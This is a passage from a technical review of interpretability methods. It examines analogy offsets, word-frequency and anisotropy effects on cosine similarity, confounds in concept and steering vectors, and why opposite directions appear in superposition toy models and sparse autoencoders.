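Li and colleagues looked for the same structure among SAE features, without specifying the relations in advance. They computed the differences between all pairs of feature directions in Gemma-2-2b and clustered similar differences together. Any two pairs whose differences fell in the same cluster would form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the differences matched in direction but not in length. Li and colleagues called these shapes "crystals".

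The search found mostly noise, but this is only weak evidence that SAE features have no parallelograms. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, and hardly any of them will have a relation we can name, so a search could easily miss a few hundred good parallelograms. To find out what was wrong, Li and colleagues examined the model's own activations in early layers, using lists of word pairs with known relations such as country and capital. They found that the four-word shapes were still far from parallelograms and attributed this to irrelevant properties such as word length.

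Li and colleagues then applied linear discriminant analysis, which uses the relation labels to find directions that separate the offsets of different relations widely compared with the spread within each relation. Projecting onto those directions discards the others, including word length. The parallelograms became much cleaner, and the offsets formed tight clusters by relation. They conclude that "distractor features can hide existing crystals." But the cleaner parallelograms came from activations, so the negative result for SAE features still stands.

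The projection itself may also have created some or all of the improvement. Suppose we have three perpendicular offsets, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If we label the first two "capital of" and the third "plural of", projecting onto (1, 1, 0) gives 1, 1 and 0, so the two "capital of" offsets match perfectly. If we instead label the first and third "capital of", projecting onto (1, 0, 1) gives 1, 0 and 1, so those two also match perfectly. Such a projection exists for any labels as long as the offsets are linearly independent. Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so with fewer word pairs than that, some projection can usually cluster even randomly labeled offsets perfectly. Practical versions of the method often restrict the solution, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

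The two standard checks are to fit the projection on some pairs and measure the parallelograms on others, and to shuffle the relation labels and fit it again. Li and colleagues report neither for this step. Their paper does include an 80–20 split and permutation tests, but for a separate analysis of feature "lobes". Still, overfitting alone does not easily explain why the clusters separated more easily in layer 12 than in early layers, because a projection that merely overfit the labels should have done about as well in every layer.

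*Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) gives an example of a shuffled-label check. Randomly reassigning the relation labels among pairs of concepts reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling three relations apart to about one third, the rate expected by chance.

Even a projection that passes both checks could be detecting categories rather than pairings. A projection fitted on country–capital and singular–plural pairs would probably place the offset from Spain to Madrid correctly, even if neither word was in the fitting data. It would probably treat the offset from Spain to Oslo the same way, since that also runs from a country to a capital. Testing whether the projection detects pairings requires shuffling the end words within each relation, as Fournier and colleagues do.

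### Offset arithmetic in hidden states

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested offset arithmetic in the hidden states of language models (the activations at some layer). Their scores range from almost zero to 80%, partly because they used different layers and candidate lists.

In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) fed single words to several models and used the final hidden state as each word's embedding. They then used these embeddings to answer the BATS analogy questions, choosing from about 80,000 candidate words, excluding the input words. They also reported a baseline that ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbor of one input word. The inflection scores were as follows.

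| Vectors | Offset arithmetic | Nearest neighbor only |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.775 | 0.394 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 0.761 | 0.276 |
| Llama 2 | 0.230 | 0.130 |
| OLMo | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Mistral | 0.084 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 | 0.079 | 0.100 |

For Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, adding the offset gave worse answers than leaving it out. OpenAI's ada-002, a model designed to produce embeddings, did about as well as word2vec. Llama 3 could still have a direction for the past tense, because the final hidden state may be the wrong place to look for information about a word. The model uses that state to predict the next token, and an isolated word provides little context for the prediction.

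Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, got much better results from Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and compared layers. They also multiplied the hidden states by a matrix built from 80 "concept induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that copy the meaning of earlier words, which raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For example, Athens − Greece + China gave Beijing. A similar matrix built from "token induction heads", which copy exact spellings, worked better for changes of form such as code–coding.

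Unlike the projection in Li and colleagues' study, this matrix wasn't fitted to relation labels. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, had identified the heads by their role in copying text. The input words also seem to have stayed among the candidates, since many of the errors were input words. So Beijing had to rank above both China and Athens, which is harder than the usual test. But the candidates were only the words used in the task, which for capitals means a short list of countries and cities instead of a whole vocabulary.

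Feucht and colleagues compared their result with chance, with the token heads and with the sum of all attention heads, but not with shuffled pairs. The comparison with all heads shows that the choice of heads matters, but not why. The concept heads could make matched offsets more parallel by removing irrelevant information, or they could just move countries and capitals further apart, which would also help Beijing rank above China. Computing the pairing consistency before and after the transformation would help distinguish these explanations, using only the vectors they already have.

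They also give a good reason why no single offset can represent some relations. If "impossible" is the opposite of "possible", then "possible" is the opposite of "impossible", so an offset for "opposite" would have to equal its own negative, which only the zero vector does. The same is true of any symmetric relation, including synonymy, and this may partly explain why lexicographic relations had the lowest concentration in word2vec.

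A relation may also have a simple form other than an offset in a language model. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tried to predict GPT-J's output for a BATS relation from its middle-layer state for the input word. They fitted each predictor on eight pairs and tested it on others, counting a success when it gave the same top token as the model. For inflection and derivation, adding a fixed vector failed, multiplying by a matrix succeeded 90% of the time, and doing both succeeded 95% of the time. For the other relations, the matrix alone succeeded 40% of the time and the combination 61%, so adding the vector to the matrix helped more than it did for inflection and derivation.

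This looks like the reverse of the word2vec results, where grammar had the clearest offsets, but Xia and Kalita compared a word's middle-layer state with the state that produces the answer many layers later, rather than two words at the same layer. A model could encode "walk" and "walked" with a consistent offset at one layer and still need a matrix to get from either to its final output. The success of addition on encyclopedic relations should also be interpreted carefully, because one of their additive predictors was the average difference between output and input states, which would be the same for shuffled pairs. Adding this average can move the state towards the right category of answer, such as colors, but the input state has to supply the information that picks out the right color.

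The evidence from larger models is weak so far. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked people to rate how similar the two relations were in 4,048 analogies, and tested whether the cosine between the two offsets predicted the ratings. The standardized regression coefficient was 0.193 in GloVe, compared with 0.033 to 0.094 in the residual streams of DeepSeek-V3.1, two Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. Putting the words into a full analogy made the predictions even weaker.

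The support mentioned in the title comes from the models' answers. People rated most models' completions as better than human ones on average, and the advantage was larger where the completions came closer to a parallelogram in GloVe. Liu and colleagues found "little evidence" that the models represent analogies as parallelograms internally. Their test averages over layers and uses the whole hidden state, so it could miss a pattern confined to a few directions, like the one Feucht and colleagues found. But it does show that a much better model can complete analogies well without its vectors forming better parallelograms.

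Training can produce such offsets, at least in small models. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two invented sets of entities with identical networks of relations. A special token marked questions about an entity's counterpart in the other set, and some of these questions were held out of training. The models learned to answer the held-out questions only after the two sets of vectors had become geometrically aligned, and they did so by adding a roughly constant vector to the entity's vector. Memorized pairs can't explain this result, because the models never saw those pairs in training. The researchers report similar signs in pretrained language models, where the alignment develops from layer to layer, but relations in ordinary text are far less regular than the ones they designed.

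The most careful controls in this group are in Mathewson's (2026) *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, which studies Meta's translation model NLLB-200. Mathewson took the encoder's representations of 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and measured whether the offset between two concepts pointed the same way in every language. The raw consistency correlated at 0.84 with the distance between the two concepts' average positions. The category problem therefore applies here too, with a cluster for each concept instead of one for countries and one for capitals.

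Mathewson therefore tested whether related concepts were more consistent than their distance predicted, and found that they were (p = 0.003). In another test, he removed the common shift by subtracting each concept's average and each language's average from the vectors. The remainders for related concepts still tended to agree within a language, scoring 0.17 compared with 0.00 for control pairs. So part of the alignment is specific to the pairing, though a much smaller part than the raw cosines suggest. His test follows one pair of concepts through many languages, whereas "capital of" would have to hold for many different pairs in one language. The same subtraction would work there. After subtracting the average country and the average capital, one could check whether the remainder for France is closer to the remainder for Paris than to the one for Beijing.

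## Word frequency and shared components in cosine similarity

Tests of analogies and parallelograms rely on cosines, and a cosine depends on everything in the two vectors, including parts that have nothing to do with meaning. Suppose two word vectors are c + u and c + w, where c is the same for both words. Their dot product is

(c + u)·(c + w) = ‖c‖² + c·(u + w) + u·w.

Only the last term compares what is specific to each word, and the first term is much larger if c is long. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, even though they would be perpendicular without their shared first coordinate.

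A component that is identical in every vector raises all the cosines but mostly preserves their order, so the most similar pairs still come out on top. A component that varies between words can change the order. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 for frequent words and −3 for rare ones, and the other two coordinates stand for meaning:

- doctor (3, 1, 0)
- physician (−3, 1, 0)
- river (3, 0, 1)
- brook (−3, 0, 1)

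"Doctor" has a cosine of 0.9 with "river", although they have no meaning in common, and −0.8 with "physician", although those two words have the same meaning coordinates.

### Frequency in static word embeddings

Real word embeddings contain something like that first coordinate. Schnabel and colleagues showed in 2015 that a classifier can tell from a word's vector whether the word is frequent or rare, and later studies found frequency information in the leading principal components. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues measured how frequency affects cosine similarity. They sorted the vocabulary of English Wikipedia into frequency bands and averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for each combination of bands. In word2vec, GloVe and FastText (an extension of word2vec), pairs of frequent words had the highest average cosine.

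To test whether frequent words have similar vectors because they are closer in meaning, researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order and trained new vectors on the result. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but made its neighbors random, so the new vectors could not reflect meaning. The cosines still depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training method and settings tested, and the first two principal components followed frequency even more closely than before. In shuffled text, all frequent words have about the same mixture of neighbors, which probably explains why their vectors end up close together, while rare words have a few accidental neighbors and spread out.

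The effect matters for measurements of social bias, which often use a difference between average cosines:

bias(x) = mean cos(x, female words) − mean cos(x, male words).

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) computed this score for all the words in a set of published GloVe vectors. The 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. The same pattern appeared in vectors trained on shuffled text, where no word can have a gendered context. Frequent words are probably closer to "he" because it is also frequent, occurring 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia corpus compared with 3.5 million for "she". A score computed directly from word counts, log P(x | female words) − log P(x | male words), showed no clear dependence on frequency, but it misses indirect associations, such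 as those through synonyms.

The 2022 study also made "he" rarer without changing how it was used, by deleting random sentences that contained it. When "he" became rare enough, the GloVe scores for "war" and "battle" became female, even more so than the score for "hostess". "Lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". The same effect appeared for "african" versus "european" and "rich" versus "poor". A ranking of the most gendered words in a corpus can depend on how often the reference words occur, so it is hard to interpret unless those words have similar frequencies. As with the analogy tests, this doesn't mean that the vectors are unbiased.

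### Frequent words in BERT

BERT produces a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) took ten occurrences of each of 500 words and found the smallest sphere that contained each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated at 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They also trained a classifier to identify a word from one of its vectors. It was wrong 3% of the time for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training text, and 40% of the time for words that occurred more than 10 million times.

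Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, then compared BERT's cosines with human judgments. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences in which experts had marked whether a shared word has the same meaning in both. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in "avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball", but "carry" has different meanings when someone carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. A rule that counted every cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning" matched the experts' labels 66% of the time. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts had marked 54% as having the same meaning, but the cosine rule gave only 25%.

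Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, which could explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues therefore analyzed the "same" and "different" pairs separately, and controlled for the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. Cosines still fell as frequency rose. A second dataset, with ratings from 1 to 10, gave the same result for pairs of different words. The error can be large. In the 2021 study, the ratings predicted from BERT's cosines were 5.8 for "alcohol" and "chemistry", which people rated 3.6, and 0.76 for "eliminate" and "out", which people rated 4.4.

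In BERT, frequency lowers cosines, whereas in word2vec, pairs of frequent words have higher cosines. The comparison isn't exact, because Valentini's group averaged over random pairs and Zhou's held the human judgment fixed. But it shows that no simple adjustment for frequency works for every kind of vector. Even within BERT, adding frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosines raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

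Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in country names. On average, the spheres for African countries had 85% of the radius of those for North American countries, and the names of African and South American countries were closer to one another than those of North American and European countries. A map of countries drawn from these vectors would partly reflect how much text BERT had seen about each region.

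### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Even without differences in frequency, the vectors of many language models share a common direction, called anisotropy, which makes unrelated items look similar. The usual measure is the average cosine between randomly chosen words. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to individual dimensions. The cosine of x and y is the sum of xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖‖y‖) over all dimensions i, so they added up each dimension's contribution over 500,000 random pairs. They then deleted the largest contributors and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones.

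| Vectors | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top three dimensions | Variance in cosines explained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 95% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.7% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 30% | 95% |

The last column is more worrying because the dominant dimensions in these models also varied a lot, so ranking pairs by cosine mostly meant ranking them by three of the 768 dimensions. A dimension with a large but constant value would raise every cosine without affecting which pairs look most similar. Many of the dominant dimensions depended on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, despite their large effect on cosine. This mismatch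 was smaller in BERT.

Average cosines differ so much among newer models that a single cosine is hard to interpret without the average for the same model and layer. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the input embeddings of eight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found average cosines of 0.016 to 0.030. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) looked deeper in the network and found that the last hidden states of different prompts have an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in Pythia. A cosine that is ordinary in Pythia would therefore be unusually high in Llama. The way researchers extract the vectors can matter as much as the model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The final states had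 an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.45 for vectors made by averaging the same model's token outputs.

An early explanation of anisotropy also relied on frequency, holding that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction. This can't fully explain anisotropy, because Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high average cosines in models that take characters or bytes as input, and in many speech and image models. They also found that even an untrained transformer layer made its inputs slightly more similar to one another.

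### Token frequency in more recent models

The best evidence on word frequency in more recent models concerns the last layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo 2. In each model, they found between 4 and 38 dimensions whose values were among the most extreme 1% for at least half of 50,000 passages. In most models, these dimensions raised the probability of common tokens such as "the" and "in".

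Unlike the dominant dimensions in GPT-2, most of these were important to the model. Setting 38 of them to zero in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lowered its next-token prediction accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing 38 random dimensions changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. The OPT and Gemma models lost almost no accuracy. Macocco and colleagues didn't measure cosines, but values this extreme would strongly affect any cosine computed at the last layer. Two contexts could then look alike because both are likely to continue with a common word. The frequency involved here is that of the token the model is about to predict, whereas Zhou and colleagues studied the frequency of the word the model was reading.

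There is little evidence on whether frequency affects the cosine similarity between sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that SAEs reconstruct the activations for frequent token sequences more accurately and with fewer features. So frequency affects what the dictionary learns, but this result doesn't show whether it affects the angles between feature directions. A simple test would be to take random pairs of features and check whether their cosine similarity depends on how often each feature is active, as Valentini and colleagues did with words.

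### What concept vectors have in common

Concept vectors avoid the simplest form of anisotropy, because subtracting one mean from another cancels any component that every activation contains. They can still share components that come from the comparison texts or from the texts that express the concepts.

The effect of the comparison texts is easy to calculate. Let a, h and n be the mean activations on angry, happy and neutral texts, and suppose that all three have length 1 and are perpendicular. The concept vectors are a − n and h − n, and

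(a − n)·(h − n) = a·h − a·n − n·h + n·n = 1.

The two concept vectors each have length √2, and their cosine is 0.5. They look fairly similar, even though the two original means are unrelated, because the same neutral mean was subtracted from each.

The texts that express the concepts can share a topic, a template or an author. *HyperSteer* (2025), in which a second network produces steering vectors on request, attributes some of the similarity between vectors for different concepts to their shared prompt templates. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that factors unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their emotion vectors' readings. They ran the model on neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half the variance in its activations, and removed those directions from the vectors. They report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step, and that some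 confounds from the dataset probably remain.

Replications in other models suggest that the choice of stories matters. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write stories about the same 171 emotions, then used each set of stories to extract emotion vectors from both models. The main axis of the vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness in all four combinations, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. The second axis's correlation with human ratings of intensity depended on which model wrote the stories. With Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma, but with Apertus's stories it was no more than 0.21 in either model. Since Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, the difference seems to come from the texts. The pleasantness axis is therefore much better supported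 than the intensity axis.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven sources of material, including stories, photographs of faces and generated images, in three models. For each model and source, the study computed the similarities among vectors for six emotions, then correlated these patterns. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models with the same source, but 0.66 between different sources in the same model. Six emotions give only 15 pairs, so these correlations are rough. But the results differed even between two collections of face photographs, with disgust near anger in one and closer to happiness in the other. A claim that a model represents disgust as close to happiness would be premature if another set of photographs could reverse it.

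A low cosine can also be misleading. In one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31, yet adding either one had similar effects on how the model interpreted faces. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25 can share a component of length 0.5, and that component may produce most of the effect, while the rest of each vector reflects whether it came from text or images.

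### Building the vectors from disjoint halves

Directions built from the same data can share a component, and the most direct measurement of this comes from speech. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) played recordings of ten speakers through Moshi, an open model that listens and talks at the same time. Each emotion's direction was a concept vector computed against neutral recordings. Kuli first built the directions from all ten speakers, then rebuilt them from separate halves of the speakers so that no voice contributed to both directions in a comparison. With the speakers separated, the cosines between different emotions fell by about a third.

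Kuli attributes that third to speaker identity. The label may be slightly too simple, because subtracting the neutral mean should mostly cancel anything constant in a person's voice, as long as the same people recorded both the emotional and neutral speech. It doesn't cancel the ways those particular people depart from neutral speech. For instance, one speaker may get louder for every emotion. Either way, that third depends on who was sampled, and a new set of speakers would not reproduce it.

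Splitting the speakers also shows how high a cosine to expect. The two directions for "happy", one from each half, had a cosine of only 0.60, and the cosine between "happy" and "surprise" was 0.59. Two different emotions were therefore almost as similar as one emotion was to itself, which the 0.59 alone wouldn't show. "Angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". "Sad" was clearly separate, since its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. Kuli subtracted a neutral mean from "sad" as well, so the neutral recordings can't be the only reason the other three were so close.

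The effects of steering were consistent with the similarities between the directions. Adding the "sad" direction made Moshi sound sad, but adding the "surprise" direction made it sound happy, according to an emotion classifier. However, a probe correctly classified recordings as angry, happy or surprised 66% of the time at one layer and 68% at another, compared with 33% by chance. The model's activations therefore distinguished the three emotions even though their mean directions were nearly parallel. This makes nearly parallel concept vectors weak evidence that a model treats two concepts as the same.

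### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it removes | Real signal it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | The average of the set | Whatever all the concepts have in common, such as being emotions |
| Standardising | The average, and differences in spread between coordinates | The extra weight of a coordinate that varies a lot because it matters |
| Removing top components | The directions of greatest variation | The main axis of meaning |
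| Matching on frequency | Differences in frequency between the words compared | Words with no match, and differences in meaning that go with frequency |
| Disjoint halves | Accidents of particular texts or speakers | Nothing systematic, but smaller samples make true similarities look weaker |

The four-word example shows how the first three differ. Centring leaves "doctor" and "river" at 0.89 and "doctor" and "physician" at −0.89, because the frequency coordinate already averages zero and its large spread is the problem. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, gives −0.33 and 0.33, so the pair with the same meaning is now the more similar one. Removing the top component after centring deletes frequency completely and gives −1 and 1. (The −1 comes from centring a set that contains only two meanings.)

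Timkey and van Schijndel tested the same remedies against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best overall, failing to help only in BERT's early layers. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions had very high variance, as in the example. Removing the top seven components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and the result depended heavily on how many components they removed. They also replaced each value with its rank within the vector, which limits the influence of extreme values. This helped everywhere, but often less than standardising.

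All of these methods use only averages and variances, which don't distinguish nuisance components from meaningful ones. If the first coordinate in the example had been pleasantness instead of frequency, the same steps would have removed the most important information about the words. Similarly, removing the top component of emotion vectors would mostly remove pleasantness. Finding the components in neutral text, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, is safer because pleasantness should vary less there. Whitening, which equalises the variance in every direction, carries the same risk as standardising.

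Kuli tried removing the leading component of the four emotion directions, which was closely aligned with angry, happy and surprise but not with sad. Removing all of it lowered the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to −0.56, but the "angry" direction stopped working, and the classifier's average probability of anger fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Removing only half raised that probability to 0.29 and made anger more likely than happiness for the first time. For "surprise", removing any amount worsened the results. The shared component was evidently part of what made speech sound angry, so a lower cosine did not indicate a better vector.

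Matching on frequency is safer because it changes which words are selected and leaves the vectors alone, but it isn't always possible. For example, "she" is less common than "he" in Wikipedia, and word selection can't change that, although researchers can repeat or drop sentences before training. Valentini and colleagues also point out that the difference in frequency is itself a kind of bias. Researchers who remove it by matching should report it separately, which requires only a word count.

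Another option is to choose texts that differ only in the concept. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used 100 pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", so subject and template cancel within each pair. They then added the resulting vectors during image generation. In one model, UniAR, these vectors had on average 84% of the effect of vectors extracted from images. A direction that reflected only the wording of the sentences would be unlikely to affect images this much.

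Most studies of concept vectors could use disjoint halves of their data with little extra work. With the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used, one could build the joy vector from 50 of the 100 topics and the sadness vector from the other 50, then compare their cosine with the cosine between two joy vectors built from the same halves. The vectors would still share whatever is common to all the stories because one model wrote them. Removing that as well requires a second writer, as in the study by van der Ben and colleagues.

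## Where opposing directions come from

Two vectors may point in opposite directions because the concepts they represent have opposite meanings, but there are at least three other possible reasons. The researcher may have subtracted one from the other, or subtracted their average from both. The network may have put two unrelated features on one axis to save space. Or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have used two features for a single quantity because its activations can't be negative. Any of these can produce a cosine close to −1, so we can't identify the cause from the cosine alone.

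### Opposites created by subtraction

Suppose a researcher defines an honesty vector as the mean activation on texts about honesty minus the mean on texts about deception. The deception vector, defined by the reverse subtraction, is the honesty vector multiplied by −1. Their cosine is therefore −1 whatever the model has learned. It would also be −1 for unrelated topics, such as honesty and beekeeping, if their vectors were defined this way.

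Centring has a related effect. Take k vectors and subtract their average from each, giving v₁, …, v_k. These add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖² = (sum of ‖v_i‖²) + (sum of v_i·v_j over all i ≠ j).

If all the centred vectors have length L, the first sum is kL². The second has k(k − 1) terms, so it is k(k − 1)L² times the average cosine. Therefore

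average cosine = −1/(k − 1).

If n vectors have equal length and sum to zero, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1). That is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three, −0.2 for six and −0.006 for 171. If the lengths differ, the formula is no longer exact, but the average dot product is still negative.

Centring two different vectors, by subtracting their average from each, makes them opposites even if they were similar. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a dot product of 8 and a squared length of 10 each, so their cosine is 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. In general, centring turns a and b into (a − b)/2 and −(a − b)/2. The same happens to the means of two groups of equal size when all the activations are centred together. If the groups are unequal, the centred means still point in opposite directions, but the smaller group's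 mean is longer. So if the activations for a set of positive and negative texts are centred together, finding that the two group means point in opposite directions is not evidence about the model.

In a large set, the forced average is too small to explain a strongly negative cosine, but centring still determines where zero is. Suppose emotion vectors differ only in pleasantness, with joy at 5 and sadness at 1. If the emotions on the researcher's list average 3, centring moves joy to 2 and sadness to −2, and their cosine is −1. If the list contains enough unpleasant emotions to bring the average down to 0, joy and sadness stay at 5 and 1, and their cosine is +1. Real emotion vectors vary in many dimensions, which makes the effect less extreme, but the sign of a cosine can still depend on which other emotions the researcher included.

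A neutral baseline doesn't depend on the list, but it biases the cosine upwards, as in the previous section's example of angry and happy texts. Other changes of coordinates also change the angle. For example, whitening can make joy and sadness look perpendicular.

### Unrelated features on one axis

Networks can also learn opposite directions for unrelated concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The features were independent and had no meaning, so no two were more closely related than any others.

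When every feature was always active, a network with 20 features and five dimensions stored the five most important ones and left out the rest. As the features became active less often, it stored more of them, at first by giving two features exactly opposite directions.

A one-dimensional case shows why this works. Let h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.7 and the reconstructions are 0.7 and 0, which is exactly right. If x₂ is 0.4 instead, h is 0.3 and the reconstructions are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong. But if each feature is independently active 5% of the time, both are active in only 1 of 400 cases on average. Two features can therefore share an axis with little average error, as long as they rarely occur together.

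Exact opposites are only one of several arrangements. With five features in two dimensions, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs when features were absent 80% of the time, and stored all five as a pentagon when they were absent 90% of the time. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compressed 160 features, each absent 99% of the time, into 20 dimensions. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others instead of forming a neat pair with one.

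Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes from these toy models to real networks. Features of real text are not independent, and related ones can overlap helpfully, as Prieto and colleagues found with "December" and "Christmas". Still, if a language model stored features for tax law and figure skating in opposite directions, we could conclude at most that the two topics seldom appear in the same passage.

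### Opposite pairs in sparse autoencoders

The SAE itself can add another kind of opposite pair, because standard designs don't allow negative coefficients. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that if a model represents a quantity by moving both ways along a direction d, such an SAE needs one feature for d and another for −d. They propose a version that keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. When they gave it pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

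Zhu and colleagues found that this version reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs at most settings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse reconstruction in both models tested, possibly because of differences in training. It isn't clear which design is better overall, but the need for two features follows from the rule against negative coefficients.

The clearest examples are features that are active very often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Each SAE feature has two vectors: an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. For feature i, they define the antipodality score as

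s_i = the largest value, over all other features j, of cos(enc_i, enc_j) × cos(dec_i, dec_j).

If both vectors of feature j point almost exactly opposite to those of the other feature, both cosines are near −1 and the score is near 1. Two nearly identical features would also score near 1, but a check for such duplicates found none. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Features that were active more often tended to score higher across two types of SAE, in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and in different layers.

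To find out whether the frequent features were artifacts of SAE training, the researchers removed the directions these features span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequent features. Removing the directions spanned by the same number of less frequent features didn't have this effect. The axes therefore seem to come from the model.

Splitting an axis into two features, however, comes from the SAE. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, notes that the pairs disappeared when Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used an SAE that allows negative activations. Dorrell also works out when an ideal non-negative SAE should create them. Suppose the SAE has to encode a single number x, with an adjustable starting value b and a penalty proportional to the size of each activation.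 If the penalty is small enough, the SAE reconstructs x almost perfectly, so the activation is the distance |x − b|. The total distance is smallest when b is the median of x.

- For the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4, the median is 0. All the other values lie on one side of it, so one feature is enough.
- For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2. There are values on both sides of it, so the SAE needs two features pointing in opposite directions.

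In general, a quantity that is at its minimum more than half the time gets one feature, and any other quantity gets an opposite pair. This also explains why the frequent features in Gemma were never active on more than half of the tokens, since each covers only one side of the median. The result applies to an idealized SAE and a single dimension, but it fits the observations well. The two features in a pair may therefore represent only "above the median" and "below the median" for the training text.

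Some of these quantities are easy to name, such as how far a token is from the start of its sentence. Others have no fixed meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues examined a pair of features that seemed to separate facts about casinos from looking for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model towards one feature or the other and used a language model to judge which feature's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the comparison was inconclusive in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from elsewhere. The two features in a pair had opposite directions in every text, even when they separated topics that aren't opposites, such as casinos and buyers.

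### What happens when an SAE feature is reversed

Researchers often look for the SAE feature that best matches a known direction and ignore the sign of the cosine. Bal tested whether SAE features matched in this way are active when the feature they match is present. He trained a toy model in the style of Elhage and colleagues with 32 features in eight dimensions, and the model represented 22 of the features well. He then trained an SAE with 128 features on the model's activations. Each of the 22 had a matching SAE feature with an absolute cosine above 0.9, but two of these SAE features were never active in 500 samples that contained the feature they matched.

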